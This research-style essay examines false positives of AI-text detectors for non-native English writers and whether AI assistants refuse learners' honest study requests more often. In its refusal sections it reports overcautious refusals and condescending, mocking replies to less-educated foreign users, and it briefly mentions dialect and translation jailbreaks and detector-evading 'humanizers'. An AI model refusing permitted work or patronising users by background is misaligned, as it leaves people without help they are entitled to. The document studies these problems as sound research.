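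Commercial detectors also do well on human writing in general. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three of them on 1,992 human passages, including news, reviews, novels and résumés. None wrongly flagged more than about 2.4% of any type of text. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages by established writers. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 4%, mostly fiction. Epoch AI says GPTZero still relies on perplexity and on "burstiness", which is how much the perplexity varies across a text. A detector can apparently use perplexity without making frequent false accusations, but neither test included learners' essays.

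### Where the gap may persist

Some recent evidence points the other way. Pratama (2025), in *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, tested GPTZero, ZeroGPT and DetectGPT on academic abstracts and found that their errors fell disproportionately on non-native speakers and on certain disciplines. Langford mentions a journal study in which Turnitin was right about 61% of 192 texts by learners of English, and Originality.ai about 69%. The errors include AI text that the detectors missed as well as false accusations, so these figures don't show how many honest learners were at risk.

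Detectors differ widely in how often they flag non-native writing. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts by non-native English speakers from before 2023. The manuscripts came from an editing company that employs one of the three researchers. Four detectors that use simple measures of predictability flagged practically all the manuscripts, while Binoculars, which compares the probabilities from two language models, flagged almost none.

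The figures near 100% are weaker evidence of bias than they seem, because Park and colleagues applied one threshold to all 13 detectors without adjusting it for each, and had no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison. A detector that flags every text would flag native and non-native writers at the same rate. RoBERTa, an older open-source detector, flagged 93% of these manuscripts, but in Jabarian and Imas's test it also flagged 31% to 78% of ordinary human passages, depending on their type. Editing by native speakers did not reliably lower false positive rates. One detector's rate fell from 17% to 8% after editing, but another's rose from 25% to 32%.

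The number of false accusations also depends on how people read a detector's verdict. GPTZero can label a text as human, AI or mixed, with a confidence level. Isley and colleagues counted only high-confidence AI verdicts. When they also counted mixed and lower-confidence verdicts, the false positive rate per essay rose about tenfold. A teacher who treats any hint of AI as proof could therefore make about ten times as many false accusations with the same software. This may help explain why GPTZero wrongly flagged about 16% of human essays in a 2025 study mentioned in Qazinform's account of the *Nature* article.

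Short texts are another risk. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) found that a single threshold produced very different false positive rates for different kinds of text. It did not test non-native writing, but it recommends calibrating and testing detectors separately for groups such as non-native writers.

The evidence suggests that the leading commercial detectors have closed most or all of the gap for competent writers of essays several hundred words long. Free or outdated detectors may still have it. Whether the gap has closed for weaker learners is less certain, because much of the reassuring evidence about them comes from companies.

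### Equal error rates and unequal suspicion

A detector can flag more international applicants than domestic ones without making more mistakes about them. In the 2025 admissions cycle that Isley and colleagues studied, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. Since its error rates on essays written before ChatGPT were tiny for both groups, most of this difference probably reflects AI use, which the programme prohibited. A university that saw only the flags might wrongly conclude that the detector was biased.

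It might also draw the worse conclusion that international applicants are likely to cheat. Nearly a third of international applicants had no essay flagged as AI-written. If staff start to suspect every fluent essay from abroad, honest applicants will suffer for what others did, and changing the detector will not help them.

Human suspicion is also much less accurate than the software. Isley and colleagues gave five admissions officers 100 essays, half of them AI-written according to GPTZero. GPTZero had classed as human about a third of the essays that the officers thought were probably AI-written. The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for measured quality and for whether the essay was really AI-written. An honest applicant could therefore lose marks without being accused of using AI.

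### How AI polishing became a risk

In 2023, polishing a non-native writer's essay with AI made detectors much less likely to flag it. Newer tests show the reverse.

Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025), in *Response to "ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection"*, describe their earlier study, which compared letters to a dermatology journal from the United States with letters from three Asian countries where English is not the main language. After AI had polished the letters for readability, detectors marked 75% to 85% of them as AI-generated, regardless of the authors' language background. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, note that the detectors had classified 97% to 100% of the originals as human-written. They add that many researchers at American institutions grew up speaking another language, so the comparison between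 countries is a rough guide to native and non-native writing.

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, found the same pattern in abstracts of academic papers. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any abstract from 2013 to 2015. After the researchers asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to improve the prose of these abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of the edited versions and GPTZero flagged 38%.

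| Texts and detectors | Flagged before AI polishing | Flagged after AI polishing |
|---|---|---|
| TOEFL essays, seven detectors of 2023 | 61% | 12% |
| Letters to a dermatology journal | 0–3% | 75–85% |
| Abstracts from 2013–15, Pangram | 0% | 64% |
| Abstracts from 2013–15, GPTZero | 0% | 38% |

In the last three rows, a model had rewritten the text, so these are not false positives in the usual sense. The instructions given to Gemini also allowed more than grammar corrections. But many courses permit this kind of help, and a detector's score does not show whether the student or the model supplied the ideas.

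The cues that put a writer at risk have also changed since 2023, when plain vocabulary was one of them. In Karr and colleagues' tests, text with long words and academic vocabulary tended to score higher, although that analysis pooled original and rewritten abstracts. Writers may now be at risk if their style sounds too much like a chatbot's.

Dishonest students can use a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detection. After the researchers ran the AI-written and AI-polished abstracts through one, the detectors flagged fewer than 4% of them. A student who openly uses AI to tidy her English may therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who has AI generate an entire essay and then disguises it.

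### What false accusations do to students

A small error rate can still affect many people. Vanderbilt University ran about 75,000 papers through Turnitin in a year, according to Do. At the company's stated false positive rate of about 1%, up to 750 of those papers would have been wrongly flagged, and the university switched the detector off.

A detector's flag can lead to a long dispute. The education consultant Lucie Vágnerová told The Independent that misconduct proceedings at American colleges usually take at least several weeks and sometimes months. Many accused students tell her they sleep badly, and many seek counselling. Marley Stevens, a student at the University of North Georgia, got a zero after a detector flagged a paper on which she had used Grammarly, a writing aid the university recommended. The process lasted six months, and she lost a scholarship because of the effect on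 her grades.

A student's honest explanation can be used as evidence against them. Aformeziem describes a student in England who told a misconduct panel that they had searched Google for synonyms because English was their second language. The panel treated this as a confession to paraphrasing with AI, though the higher education ombudsman later partly upheld the student's complaint. In another case Aformeziem describes, the same detector wrongly flagged an autistic student's work twice. If a detector reacts to a person's usual style, it will keep wrongly flagging that person's work.

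Fear of being accused affects even students who have not been. In a comment on Aformeziem's article, someone from Studiosity, a company that sells study support, cites its 2026 survey with the polling firm YouGov. Among students who use AI, 75% felt stressed about false accusations, rising to 81% among international students. Some students change how they write to avoid being flagged. Qazinform reports that Lauren Jager, an American chemistry student, wrote her own statement for doctoral applications, but several online detectors classed it as almost entirely AI-generated. She made it less polished until the score dropped.

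Nobody seems to have measured how many false flags end in a penalty, or whether non-native speakers are less likely to clear their names. CELT warns that the burden of proof may fall on students who don't know how misconduct proceedings work. Meeting that burden would be even harder in a second language.

### What carries over to assistants

The 61% figure is not evidence that assistants refuse non-native speakers unfairly. A detector estimates who wrote a text, whereas an assistant guesses why someone wants help. The detector also has hundreds of words that are supposed to be the student's own, while in the mechanics example the university wrote most of the message and the learner added eight words. Assistants do assign probabilities to the words in a request, but there is no evidence that they refuse predictable requests more often.

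An accusation can also do more harm than a refusal, because an accused student may lose a scholarship, while a refused learner usually just goes without an answer. But accused students normally get a hearing, and refused learners have nobody to appeal to.

In 2023, AI-text detectors treated plain vocabulary as a sign of machine writing, although it was also common among honest learners. AI assistants might make the same mistake with blunt phrasing. A student who writes "Need the full answer" may want something to hand in, or may not have learned more polite ways of asking in English. Assistants might also treat a pasted question as more suspicious than a paraphrased one, which would disadvantage students who find paraphrasing hard. A few researchers have begun to test assistants directly, but for now these are guesses.

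The history of detectors also suggests that such a test should include non-native speakers. The seven detectors looked nearly perfect on the American essays, so a company that tested only on native speakers would have found little wrong. The test should also cover several assistants, because assistants, like detectors, differ widely.

An assistant's refusal can affect whether a detector flags a student's essay. Suppose a student writes an essay in her second language and asks an assistant to improve the English, but it refuses because the request looks like cheating. If her university uses an older detector, the refusal makes a flag more likely, because the detectors of 2023 flagged 61% of unpolished TOEFL essays and 12% of polished ones. With a newer detector, the refusal may protect her from a flag, though she still has to hand in weaker English. She may not know which detector her university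 uses, and the assistant almost certainly lacks that information.

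## Whether assistants refuse non-native speakers more often

No published study seems to have measured whether assistants refuse honest coursework requests more often when the English is weak. In several similar experiments, researchers have told models that a user is foreign or poorly educated, written prompts in dialects and other languages, and compared the answers that native and non-native speakers get. The results are mixed, and almost none of the refusals were about cheating.

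### When a model knows who is asking

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, placed a short biography of an invented user before multiple-choice questions and counted how often a model declined to answer. They used 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and 817 from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. One biography described Alexei, who comes from a small Russian village, had little schooling, likes fishing and writes "I speak English but not fancy, yes?" Another described an astrophysicist from Mumbai whose English is also imperfect. The American users included a Harvard neuroscientist and a Texan who left school early.

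| Biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.61% | 0.19% | 1.95% |
| American, highly educated | 3.32% | 0.05% | 1.16% |
| American, less educated | 3.01% | 0.02% | 1.55% |
| Foreign, highly educated | 3.77% | 0.02% | 0.60% |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9% | 0.03% | 1.83% |

Claude 3 Opus refused less educated foreign users about three times as often as users with no biography. Being foreign made almost no difference to the refusal rate for educated users, and having little education made no difference for Americans. If the two effects had added up, the rate for users with both traits would have been about 3.5%. The other two models showed no such rise for this group. In its February 2026 summary of the research, MIT News reported that "the models" refuse these users more often, but the paper's figures support this only for Claude.

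Some of Claude's refusals concerned sensitive topics. One SciQ question asks which type of bomb releases much more of its energy as heat than conventional bombs. Given no user biography, Claude answered that it was a nuclear bomb. It told a less educated Russian user that it wasn't comfortable discussing explosives, and suggested talking about fishing or folk music. In other cases Claude doubted that the user could follow the answer, describing a question as "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". The researchers reviewed the refusals manually and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 44% of Claude's responses to less educated users, compared with under 1% for highly educated users.

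SciQ consists of exam questions, but in the published examples Claude never suggests that the user is cheating. For the same bias to cause a refusal over cheating, Claude would have to infer that a user with little schooling is probably cheating, and the experiment did not test whether it does.

The biographies are also caricatures, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge, and Claude may sometimes have misunderstood what they were for. In several published replies, it speaks as if it were the villager. Asked about investing, it answers in broken English that people in its village do not worry about such matters. This looks more like bad role-play than a decision to withhold help, but a real user would still be left without an answer. The refusal figures also group users as "foreign", so we can't use them to separate the effect of weak English from the effect of coming from Russia or Iran.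 The experiment used 1,817 questions but only a handful of biographies, so a few odd phrases in one biography could have changed the average a lot.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the work in conference proceedings in March 2026, but the models they tested date from 2023 and 2024. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on models released in late 2026.

Stated identity also affected refusals by GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT in early 2024. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) sent chatbot models more than 225,000 requests, opening each conversation with an invented user's introduction. They asked for political arguments or restricted information, and kept only requests that the model refused for some users but not others. One request was "How do people cheat on tests?" GPT-3.5 refused Asian-American users more often than users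 of other ethnicities. It also refused restricted information to women more often than to men, and to fans of the Los Angeles Chargers, an American football team, more often than to fans of the Philadelphia Eagles.

The Chargers result suggests that almost any personal detail can shift a model's refusals, which is a reason for caution about the other results. Each identity had only five introductions. When Li and colleagues compared two sets written for the same ethnic group, refusals of restricted information differed significantly between the sets, so some of the apparent ethnic gap could come from the particular introductions. The experiment did not vary the users' English.

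The clearest evidence that a label can matter more than the writing concerns accuracy. Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024), in *Native Design Bias*, collected more than 12,000 prompts from 124 native and non-native speakers and gave them to five models. Without any label, Claude 3 Sonnet got about 87% of the objective tasks right for both groups. The researchers then told it which kind of speaker it was dealing with, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not:

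| Who wrote the prompt | What the researchers told Claude 3 Sonnet | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Native speaker | Native | 88% |
| Native speaker | Non-native | 63% |
| Non-native speaker | Native | 87% |
| Non-native speaker | Non-native | 63% |

Accuracy depended on the label and hardly at all on the prompt. Sonnet sometimes answered a "non-native" user in Spanish, French or Indonesian, although the prompt was in English and the instruction named no other language. GPT-4o's accuracy stayed at 93% or 94% throughout. If refusals are similarly sensitive to such labels, an assistant that remembers details between conversations might treat a learner differently for months after she mentions once that she left school at fourteen.

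### Dialects and other languages

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, separated what users say about themselves from how they write. They asked two small open models to finish sentences taken from Wikipedia, such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of". Some prompts began with a statement such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Others contained no biography but gave the instruction in African American English or in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused, but Gemma 3 12B did. Each row below covers 2,201 of Gemma's responses.

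| Prompt to Gemma 3 12B | Refusals | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English, no biography | 100 | 4.5% |
| Instruction in African American English | 119 | 5.4% |
| Instruction in Singlish | 18 | 0.8% |
| User says he is Singaporean | 414 | 18.8% |
| User says he is White | 455 | 20.7% |
| User says he is Black | 637 | 28.9% |

Haq and Saldías describe a "dialect jailbreak", in which writing in dialect gets past a model's safeguards. Models refused far less often when prompts were written in dialect than when they included a stated identity. But compared with plain standard English, only Singlish reduced refusals, and African American English slightly increased them.

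Most of the rise in refusals when users stated their identity came from having a biography at all. A man who said he was White was refused 16 points more often than someone who said nothing about himself. Saying he was Black added another 8 points, and saying he was Singaporean slightly lowered the rate. An experiment that compares foreign users only with users who have no biography could easily mistake the effect of having a biography for bias against foreigners. That effect doesn't explain the result for Claude 3 Opus, because the American biographies did not raise its refusal rate.

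Haq and Saldías also define "refusal" broadly. About 98% of Gemma's refusals were requests for clarification, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt. That is a natural response to half a sentence, and a user could answer it with one more message. They count these requests as refusals because they withhold the requested completion, put an extra burden on the user, and were more common with some identities than with others on the same sentences. Only 38 of the 1,743 refusals were outright policy blocks, too few to say much about which groups they affected.

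A model can refuse prompts in English that it doesn't refuse in another language. Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 4,900 neutral sentence openings about social groups, such as "A [group] is known for...", and machine-translated them into Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of them in English (3.4%) and none in Swahili. The English refusals included 104 openings about race or ethnicity. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused none in either language.

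GPT-5.2 may have reacted more to particular English words than to what the sentence was about. This would fit the over-refusal experiments described earlier, in which harmless wording triggered refusals. It would also fit earlier research, cited by Zhang and colleagues, in which translating harmful requests into languages with little training data got past GPT-4's safeguards nearly 80% of the time. But native Swahili speakers found mistakes in the translated prompts, including wrong names for some groups, so the English and Swahili prompts were not always equivalent.

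Other models have refused more often in some languages other than English. *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical questions in nine languages, found that GPT-4o refused 1.5% of open-ended questions in Swahili and 2% in Zulu, but none in English. With about 400 responses per language, those percentages amount to six and eight refusals. GPT-5.4, a newer model, refused about two questions out of 3,600. *IndicSafe* (2026) tested models in South Asian languages and found that Mistral 7B, a small open model, refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi. Grok 3 and GPT-4o had the lowest rates. Whether using another language raises or lowers the refusal rate evidently depends on the model, and it may also depend on the topic.

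A model can answer without refusing and still answer badly. GPT-5.2 never refused in Swahili, but 51% of its Swahili completions about race and ethnicity contained stereotypes, compared with 39% in English. Refusals contain no stereotypes, which may explain part of this difference. Gemma responded in a more negative tone to instructions written in African American English and Singlish than to users who stated the matching identity.

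Models can also answer people while judging them unfavourably. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) gave three models 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in standard American English and one in African American English. The models rated the African American English versions as less intelligent, less polite and less articulate, and the gap widened when they rated both versions together. An assistant that rates a learner's ability in the same way might give her a simplified explanation when she needs the full derivation, which an audit that counted only refusals would miss.

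### Why learner English is different

Dialect speakers share a grammar that many have used since childhood. A learner's English depends on her first language, her level and how hurried she is, and it may have no recognisable pattern. Words such as "leh" mark a message as Singaporean, but a missing "the" could come from a Russian speaker, a Korean speaker, or a native English speaker typing on a phone. Dialect speakers can also often switch to standard English, whereas a learner may know only one way to ask.

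Results in Swahili are an even poorer guide to how assistants treat non-native speakers who write in English. If GPT-5.2's refusals depend on English words, a learner who writes in English still uses them. The woman with the mechanics paper pastes in "Answer ALL questions" as the university printed it, so the cue is there however she writes the rest of her message. Asking in her first language might avoid it, but she would still have to paste the question in English or translate it.

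When Reusens and colleagues asked models to guess whether a writer was a native speaker, the models could sometimes identify non-native writers, generally from grammatical errors or awkward phrasing. When the models were neither told nor asked to guess the writer's background, their performance differed little between the two groups. GPT-4o got 94% of the objective tasks right for native writers and 93% for non-native ones, and on tasks that involved producing text, every model did better overall for the non-native group. However, most participants rated their own English as advanced, so the results are weak evidence of how models perform for someone in her second year of studying English.

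In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) ran a larger test of how models respond to weaker English. They took writing requests that real users had sent to chatbots in Chinese and had a model translate each one into several English versions of differing fluency. They scored each version from 1 to 4 on content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). They then gave 5,000 versions to 34 open models, and another model marked the answers out of five.

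More fluent requests got better answers. Each extra point on one of a request's features was associated with an answer that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. Making the model ten times larger raised the score by about 0.21 points, so a request that is weak in several respects could lower the quality of the answer as much as switching to a much smaller model.

Grammar may not be the main cause, though. The instructions for the lowest level of "content" called for vague or off-topic ideas, and vague requests deserve worse answers whoever writes them. When Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of requests with similar meanings, better spelling and vocabulary still helped, but better grammar was associated with slightly worse answers. A learner who can't explain which step confused her is probably worse off than one who writes "Need the full answer with steps, please quick," which is poor English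 but clear.

The study did not count refusals, and a model wrote the imperfect English. Real learners leave things out, copy phrases from textbooks and misjudge how polite to be, and a model asked to write badly may not do the same. Reusens and colleagues used real writers, but they too measured the quality of answers rather than refusals. There seems to be no test of refusals that uses requests written by learners.

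On this evidence, a few grammatical mistakes are unlikely to cause a large rise in refusals across all assistants. A rise is more plausible when an assistant knows that a user is foreign and had little schooling, since this effect was strong in Claude 3 Opus. But that model is now old, and assistants might treat suspected cheating differently from questions about bombs. The refusal rates in the earlier invented example, 10% for non-native speakers and 5% for native speakers, are still guesses. The true gap could be zero, or non-native speakers could be refused less often if assistants make allowances for people who appear to be struggling.

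### An audit that would answer the question

An audit could begin by giving many people the same kinds of honest study problem, such as an old exam question with no published solution or a practice exercise whose answer the student wants to check. English learners at different levels and native speakers with similar education would each write the message they would send to an assistant. The researchers should describe the situations in pictures or in the person's first language, because people given a description in English tend to copy its wording.

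Editors would then correct the English in each learner's request without adding information. Comparing the learners' original requests with native speakers' requests would show the whole gap in refusals, including any part that arises because learners say less about what they are doing. Comparing each learner's request with its corrected version would show how much of the gap comes from the English. If a learner left out "this is a past paper" because she didn't know the phrase, only the first comparison would pick up the effect of that omission.

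Each version would go to the assistants three times: with no background, with a line saying the writer is a native speaker, and with a line of similar length saying the writer learned English as an adult. The native-speaker line is needed because any biography can change the refusal rate, as happened with Gemma. Further biographies could vary schooling, since Claude 3 Opus penalised only foreign users with little education.

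The audit should also include some requests from people who are clearly cheating. Otherwise an assistant that never refuses would get a perfect score, and a school choosing between assistants would want to know that it never refuses.

A yes-or-no score for refusal would hide too much. For a worked solution, markers could list the steps a complete answer needs and count how many the assistant supplied. This would catch friendly replies that explain only the general idea. Markers should separately record when the assistant asks for clarification. Other raters, who can't see who asked, could judge whether the tone was condescending. Asking the assistant for its reasons would not be enough. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Gemma 3 12B approved loan applications in fluent English slightly more often than the same applications with errors, but mentioned the quality of the English in only about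 1% of its reasoning.

The number of requests depends on how small a gap the researchers want to detect. For refusal rates *p₁* and *p₂*, with average *p̄*, the number needed in each group is

**n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of reporting a gap when there is none. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size if it exists.

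| Refusal rates in the two groups | Requests needed per group |
|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 435 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,141 |
| 2% and 3% | 3,826 |

The lower rows may be the realistic ones. In the study of scientific misconduct described earlier, models refused 2% of legitimate requests. At that rate, 435 requests would produce only about nine refusals.

These figures assume independent requests, so an audit needs hundreds of writers as well as hundreds of questions. Sending one learner's message 435 times would measure only how the assistant treats that message, and pairing one biography with 435 questions would mostly measure how it treats that biography. Haq and Saldías used more than 2,000 sentence openings but only one instruction in each dialect, so their result for Singlish depends on a single Singlish instruction.

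An audit gets more information from the same number of writers if it compares each request with its corrected version. Suppose that, out of 435 pairs, an assistant refuses both versions of 15 requests, only the learner's version of 28, and only the corrected version of 7. It then refuses 9.9% of the learners' versions and 5.1% of the corrected ones. The 15 requests refused in both versions can't show whether wording affects refusals, so the test uses only the other 35. If wording made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 7 would occur in about one in 2,000 audits.

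The researchers could extend each conversation by one message, in which the learner replies to the refusal in her own words. Some learners would explain that the paper is six years old, and others would apologise and give up. The audit would then have a first measurement of how often honest learners recover from a refusal.

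## Who sends honest requests that look suspicious, and where else they can turn

Even if an assistant refused every group at the same rate, some groups might send more honest requests that look suspicious, or find less help after a refusal. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 give figures on who uses AI for schoolwork and who has had a private tutor, but not on how many honest requests look like cheating or how many learners found help after a refusal, so some of the argument below is inference.

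### Honest requests that resemble cheating

Learners usually check their answers in the back of the book. A learner without an answer key needs someone to solve the problem, but a student who is cheating would also write "solve this and show the steps." Including her own attempt makes her request look more innocent, though a cheating student with half-finished homework could do the same.

Learners who practise with past papers make many honest requests that look suspicious. Someone who tries ten old papers of eight questions each, and gets stuck on a quarter of the questions, might paste exam wording into an assistant 20 times. A student whose course supplies worked solutions might send only three requests, about steps that the solutions skip. At the 2% risk per request used earlier, the first learner would have about a one in three chance of at least one refusal, and the second about a 6%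 chance. The extra requests have little to do with English ability, so the added risk probably affects under-resourced learners most.

Non-native speakers probably ask what an assignment means more often than native speakers do. A student may paste in the whole assignment, with its word limit, deadline and marking criteria, and add "what I must do here?" The assistant could read this as a request to write the essay. Native speakers whose parents did not go to university may need the same help, because instructions such as "critically evaluate" have an academic meaning that people don't learn from everyday English.

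Signs of hurry are ambiguous too. De Souza Santos, Destefanis and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Use, Cheating, and Academic Integrity in Software Engineering Education*, surveyed 116 software students who described using AI in ways they thought their courses did not allow, and 78% said that a heavy workload or overlapping deadlines had made it easier or more tempting. An assistant therefore has some reason to treat a mention of a deadline as a sign of cheating. But honest students also have deadlines, and those who read and write slowly in a second language may be short of time more often.

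### When language help looks like ghostwriting

Suppose a student writes a paragraph in Vietnamese about the causes of the First World War and asks an AI assistant to translate it into English. She has supplied the argument and evidence, and the assistant supplies all the English wording. That may be a reasonable division of labour in a history course, but in an English composition course the assistant has done the work the teacher meant to mark. The assistant may receive the same message in both cases.

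Editing raises the same problem, depending on how much the model changes. Correcting "he go" to "he goes" is clearly proofreading, but a model may also replace a clumsy sentence or reorder a paragraph. Weaker writing needs more changes, so a non-native writer who asks for the same service as a native speaker may keep much less of her own wording.

Requests like these are common. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports on a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time undergraduates in the UK. That academic year, 37% had used AI to enhance or edit their writing and 31% for translation or language support. The report does not break these figures down by first language. Many of the students who edited with AI were presumably native speakers, but those who need to translate their own work into English are mostly non-native speakers.

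Schools disagree about whether this help is cheating. An English teacher in Shanghai told Shan (2026), in *AI can assist preparation for taking 'gaokao' exams*, that she finds it acceptable to polish an essay with AI, and a scholar in Australia said her university lets undergraduates do this with their own writing if they declare it. Chanenson and colleagues interviewed 18 American high school students, mostly from lower-resourced schools, for research described by the University of Chicago. Chanenson says an English teacher might allow brainstorming with ChatGPT while a maths teacher two doors away calls it cheating. Only 23% of the students surveyed by de Souza Santos and colleagues said their courses had communicated expectations about AI clearly and explicitly. An honest learner may therefore be unable to tell the assistant whether her teacher permits the help.

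Some students get similar help at home, such as a mother rewriting awkward sentences, so they don't have to send an assistant a request that looks suspicious. In *What do AI chatbots really mean for students and cheating?* (Spector, 2023), Denise Pope, who studies cheating in American high schools, said that schools could never be sure whether students had help from a parent or tutor, and did not consider it cheating. Students whose parents don't read English have to ask someone else for this help.

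### Who uses AI for schoolwork

Poorer American teenagers seem to depend more on chatbots for schoolwork. In autumn 2025, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 teenagers for the Pew Research Center report *How Teens Use and View AI*. In households with incomes below $30,000, 20% said they did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, compared with 7% in households with incomes of $75,000 or more.

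British surveys find either no difference or the opposite pattern. *Young people's use of generative AI to support literacy in 2025* (Picton, Clark and Bonafede, 2025) found that pupils who received free school meals were as likely as others to have used generative AI. It also cites research by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, in which children from better-off households were more likely to use AI for school. Stephenson and Armstrong found a smaller gap in the same direction in undergraduates' use of AI to generate text.

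| Survey | What it measured | Poorer students | Better-off students |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues, US | Do all or most schoolwork with a chatbot's help | 20% | 7% |
| Picton and colleagues, UK | Have used generative AI | 67% | 67% |
| Ofcom, UK | Use AI for school | 36% | 51% |
| Stephenson and Armstrong, UK | Have used AI to generate text this academic year | 51% | 59% |

International data match the British pattern. In the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, 46% of fifteen-year-olds in OECD countries said they used chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. Frequent users tended to come from more advantaged backgrounds and non-users from less advantaged ones, according to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*.

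These results may be compatible, because McClain and colleagues asked how much schoolwork students did with a chatbot, while the others mostly asked whether or how often students used one. Poorer teenagers could be less likely to use AI at all, while those who do use it for more of their schoolwork. The parents' answers in the Pew survey fit this: 42% of those with incomes below $30,000 said their teenager used chatbots, compared with 54% of those with $75,000 or more. But parents often don't know whether their teenager uses chatbots, and the results may differ only because the countries do.

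None of these percentages measures exposure directly. A teenager who does most of her schoolwork "with the help of" a chatbot may be asking it to explain things or copying its answers. A quarter of the young people in Picton and colleagues' survey said they usually just copied AI answers for homework. So the American figures suggest that poorer students send more requests about schoolwork, but they don't show how many of those extra requests are honest.

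There is less evidence about language and parental education. McClain and colleagues found that 18% of Black and 16% of Hispanic teenagers did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, compared with 6% of White teenagers. They did not report results by first language, and many Hispanic Americans grow up speaking English. St. Olaf College's *2026 Generative AI Use and Perceptions Student Survey* (2026) is more relevant because it lists both international students and first-generation students, whose parents typically have no degree, among the groups more likely to use AI often. The survey covers one American college, where only 13% of all students used AI often or very often.

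Even a modest difference in exposure could affect many people. Beakes reports in *Effective use of AI to support EAL learners* that more than one in five pupils in England's state schools, about 1.77 million, hear a language other than English at home or in their community. Many of them would need no special language help.

### Tutors, teachers and answer keys

A student enrolled on the mechanics course that set question 4 might have worked solutions to the weekly problem sheets, a lecturer with office hours on Tuesdays, and a tutor his parents pay for. If an assistant refuses to solve the question, he may lose a day. The woman who found the old exam paper online has none of this help, and a refusal could end her attempt to understand the question.

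Most pupils in England and Wales are somewhere between these extremes. The Sutton Trust's *Private Tutoring 2026* (2026) reports on a 2025 survey of pupils aged 11 to 17 that excluded private schools. In the best-off households, 30% of pupils had received private tutoring at some point, compared with 23% in the worst-off.

That gap is smaller than one might expect, and it is smaller still in relative terms if we compare the pupils who had never had a tutor, who made up 70% of the best-off and 77% of the worst-off. If a tutor were the only way to recover from a refusal, and everyone who had ever had one recovered, the worst-off pupils would fail to recover only 1.1 times as often as the best-off. In the invented groups at the start, learners without other help were assumed to fail three times as often.

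The true gap could be wider, because the survey counts a pupil who had three lessons years ago the same as one with a weekly tutor, and because private schools probably educate many of the children whose parents could most easily pay for tutoring. When pollsters questioned pupils in the first half of 2025, only 11% had received private tuition that year, so few, rich or poor, had a current tutor to ask.

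Schools make up some of the difference. The Sutton Trust found that 22% of the worst-off pupils had received one-to-one or small-group tutoring at school, compared with 19% of the best-off. But a separate 2025 poll of teachers indicated that 58% of schools had cut back their tutoring since the previous year.

Differences by ethnicity and region were much larger than differences by income. Among Black pupils, 64% had received private tutoring, compared with 50% of Asian pupils and 20% of White pupils. In deprived areas, 65% of Black pupils had received it, compared with 10% of White pupils. In London, 45% of pupils had had a tutor, compared with 19% in rural areas. Ethnicity is a poor guide to first language, but these figures are a reason not to assume that non-native speakers in England lack tutors. A White native speaker in a poor rural area may have fewer people to ask than a recent immigrant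 in London.

The results are similarly mixed in other countries. On average across OECD countries, about 60% of students take extra science instruction, including recorded lessons and online platforms. Advantaged students take more of it in half of the countries and economies with data. In most places, disadvantaged schools report staff shortages more often, which probably makes it harder for their pupils to get a teacher's attention after class.

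Access to answer keys depends less directly on money. English exam boards publish mark schemes for many old exams, so a pupil revising for GCSEs can often check an answer for free, though the mark scheme may not explain why it is right. Someone outside a university who uses its old papers is more likely to have questions without solutions. The tutoring survey did not cover answer keys, and household income might be a poor proxy for access to them.

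Even when office hours are available, non-native speakers can find them hard to use. A student has to explain what she doesn't understand, aloud and in English, to someone who will later mark her work. With an AI assistant, she can take ten minutes over a sentence and look up words. Students with weaker English may therefore go to staff less often, but the surveys described here don't measure this.

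Late at night, lecturers are unavailable to students of any background. In Stephenson and Armstrong's poll, 28% of undergraduates gave support outside traditional study hours as a reason to use AI. Another student liked being able to ask as often as needed "without being turned away". Better-off students can still ask the next day, but that is too late if the exam is in the morning.

Students who use AI to learn may also have other help. According to the OECD, students who frequently use AI "to help me learn" report seeking help more than occasional users and non-users do. Picton and colleagues found that about half of young people agreed that AI helped them learn or understand things when parents and teachers weren't around. Pupils on free school meals were less likely to agree than others (46% compared with 52%), though one might expect the reverse if AI were mainly making up for absent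 adults. These are averages, so there may still be a smaller number of learners for whom the assistant is the only source of help.

### Getting help after a refusal

A learner who is refused can also explain her request or ask a different assistant. Both are easier for someone who understands how the tools behave and can clearly describe what she wants. A beginner may struggle to write even "This is an old paper and the university published no solutions", or may not realise that an explanation could change the assistant's response.

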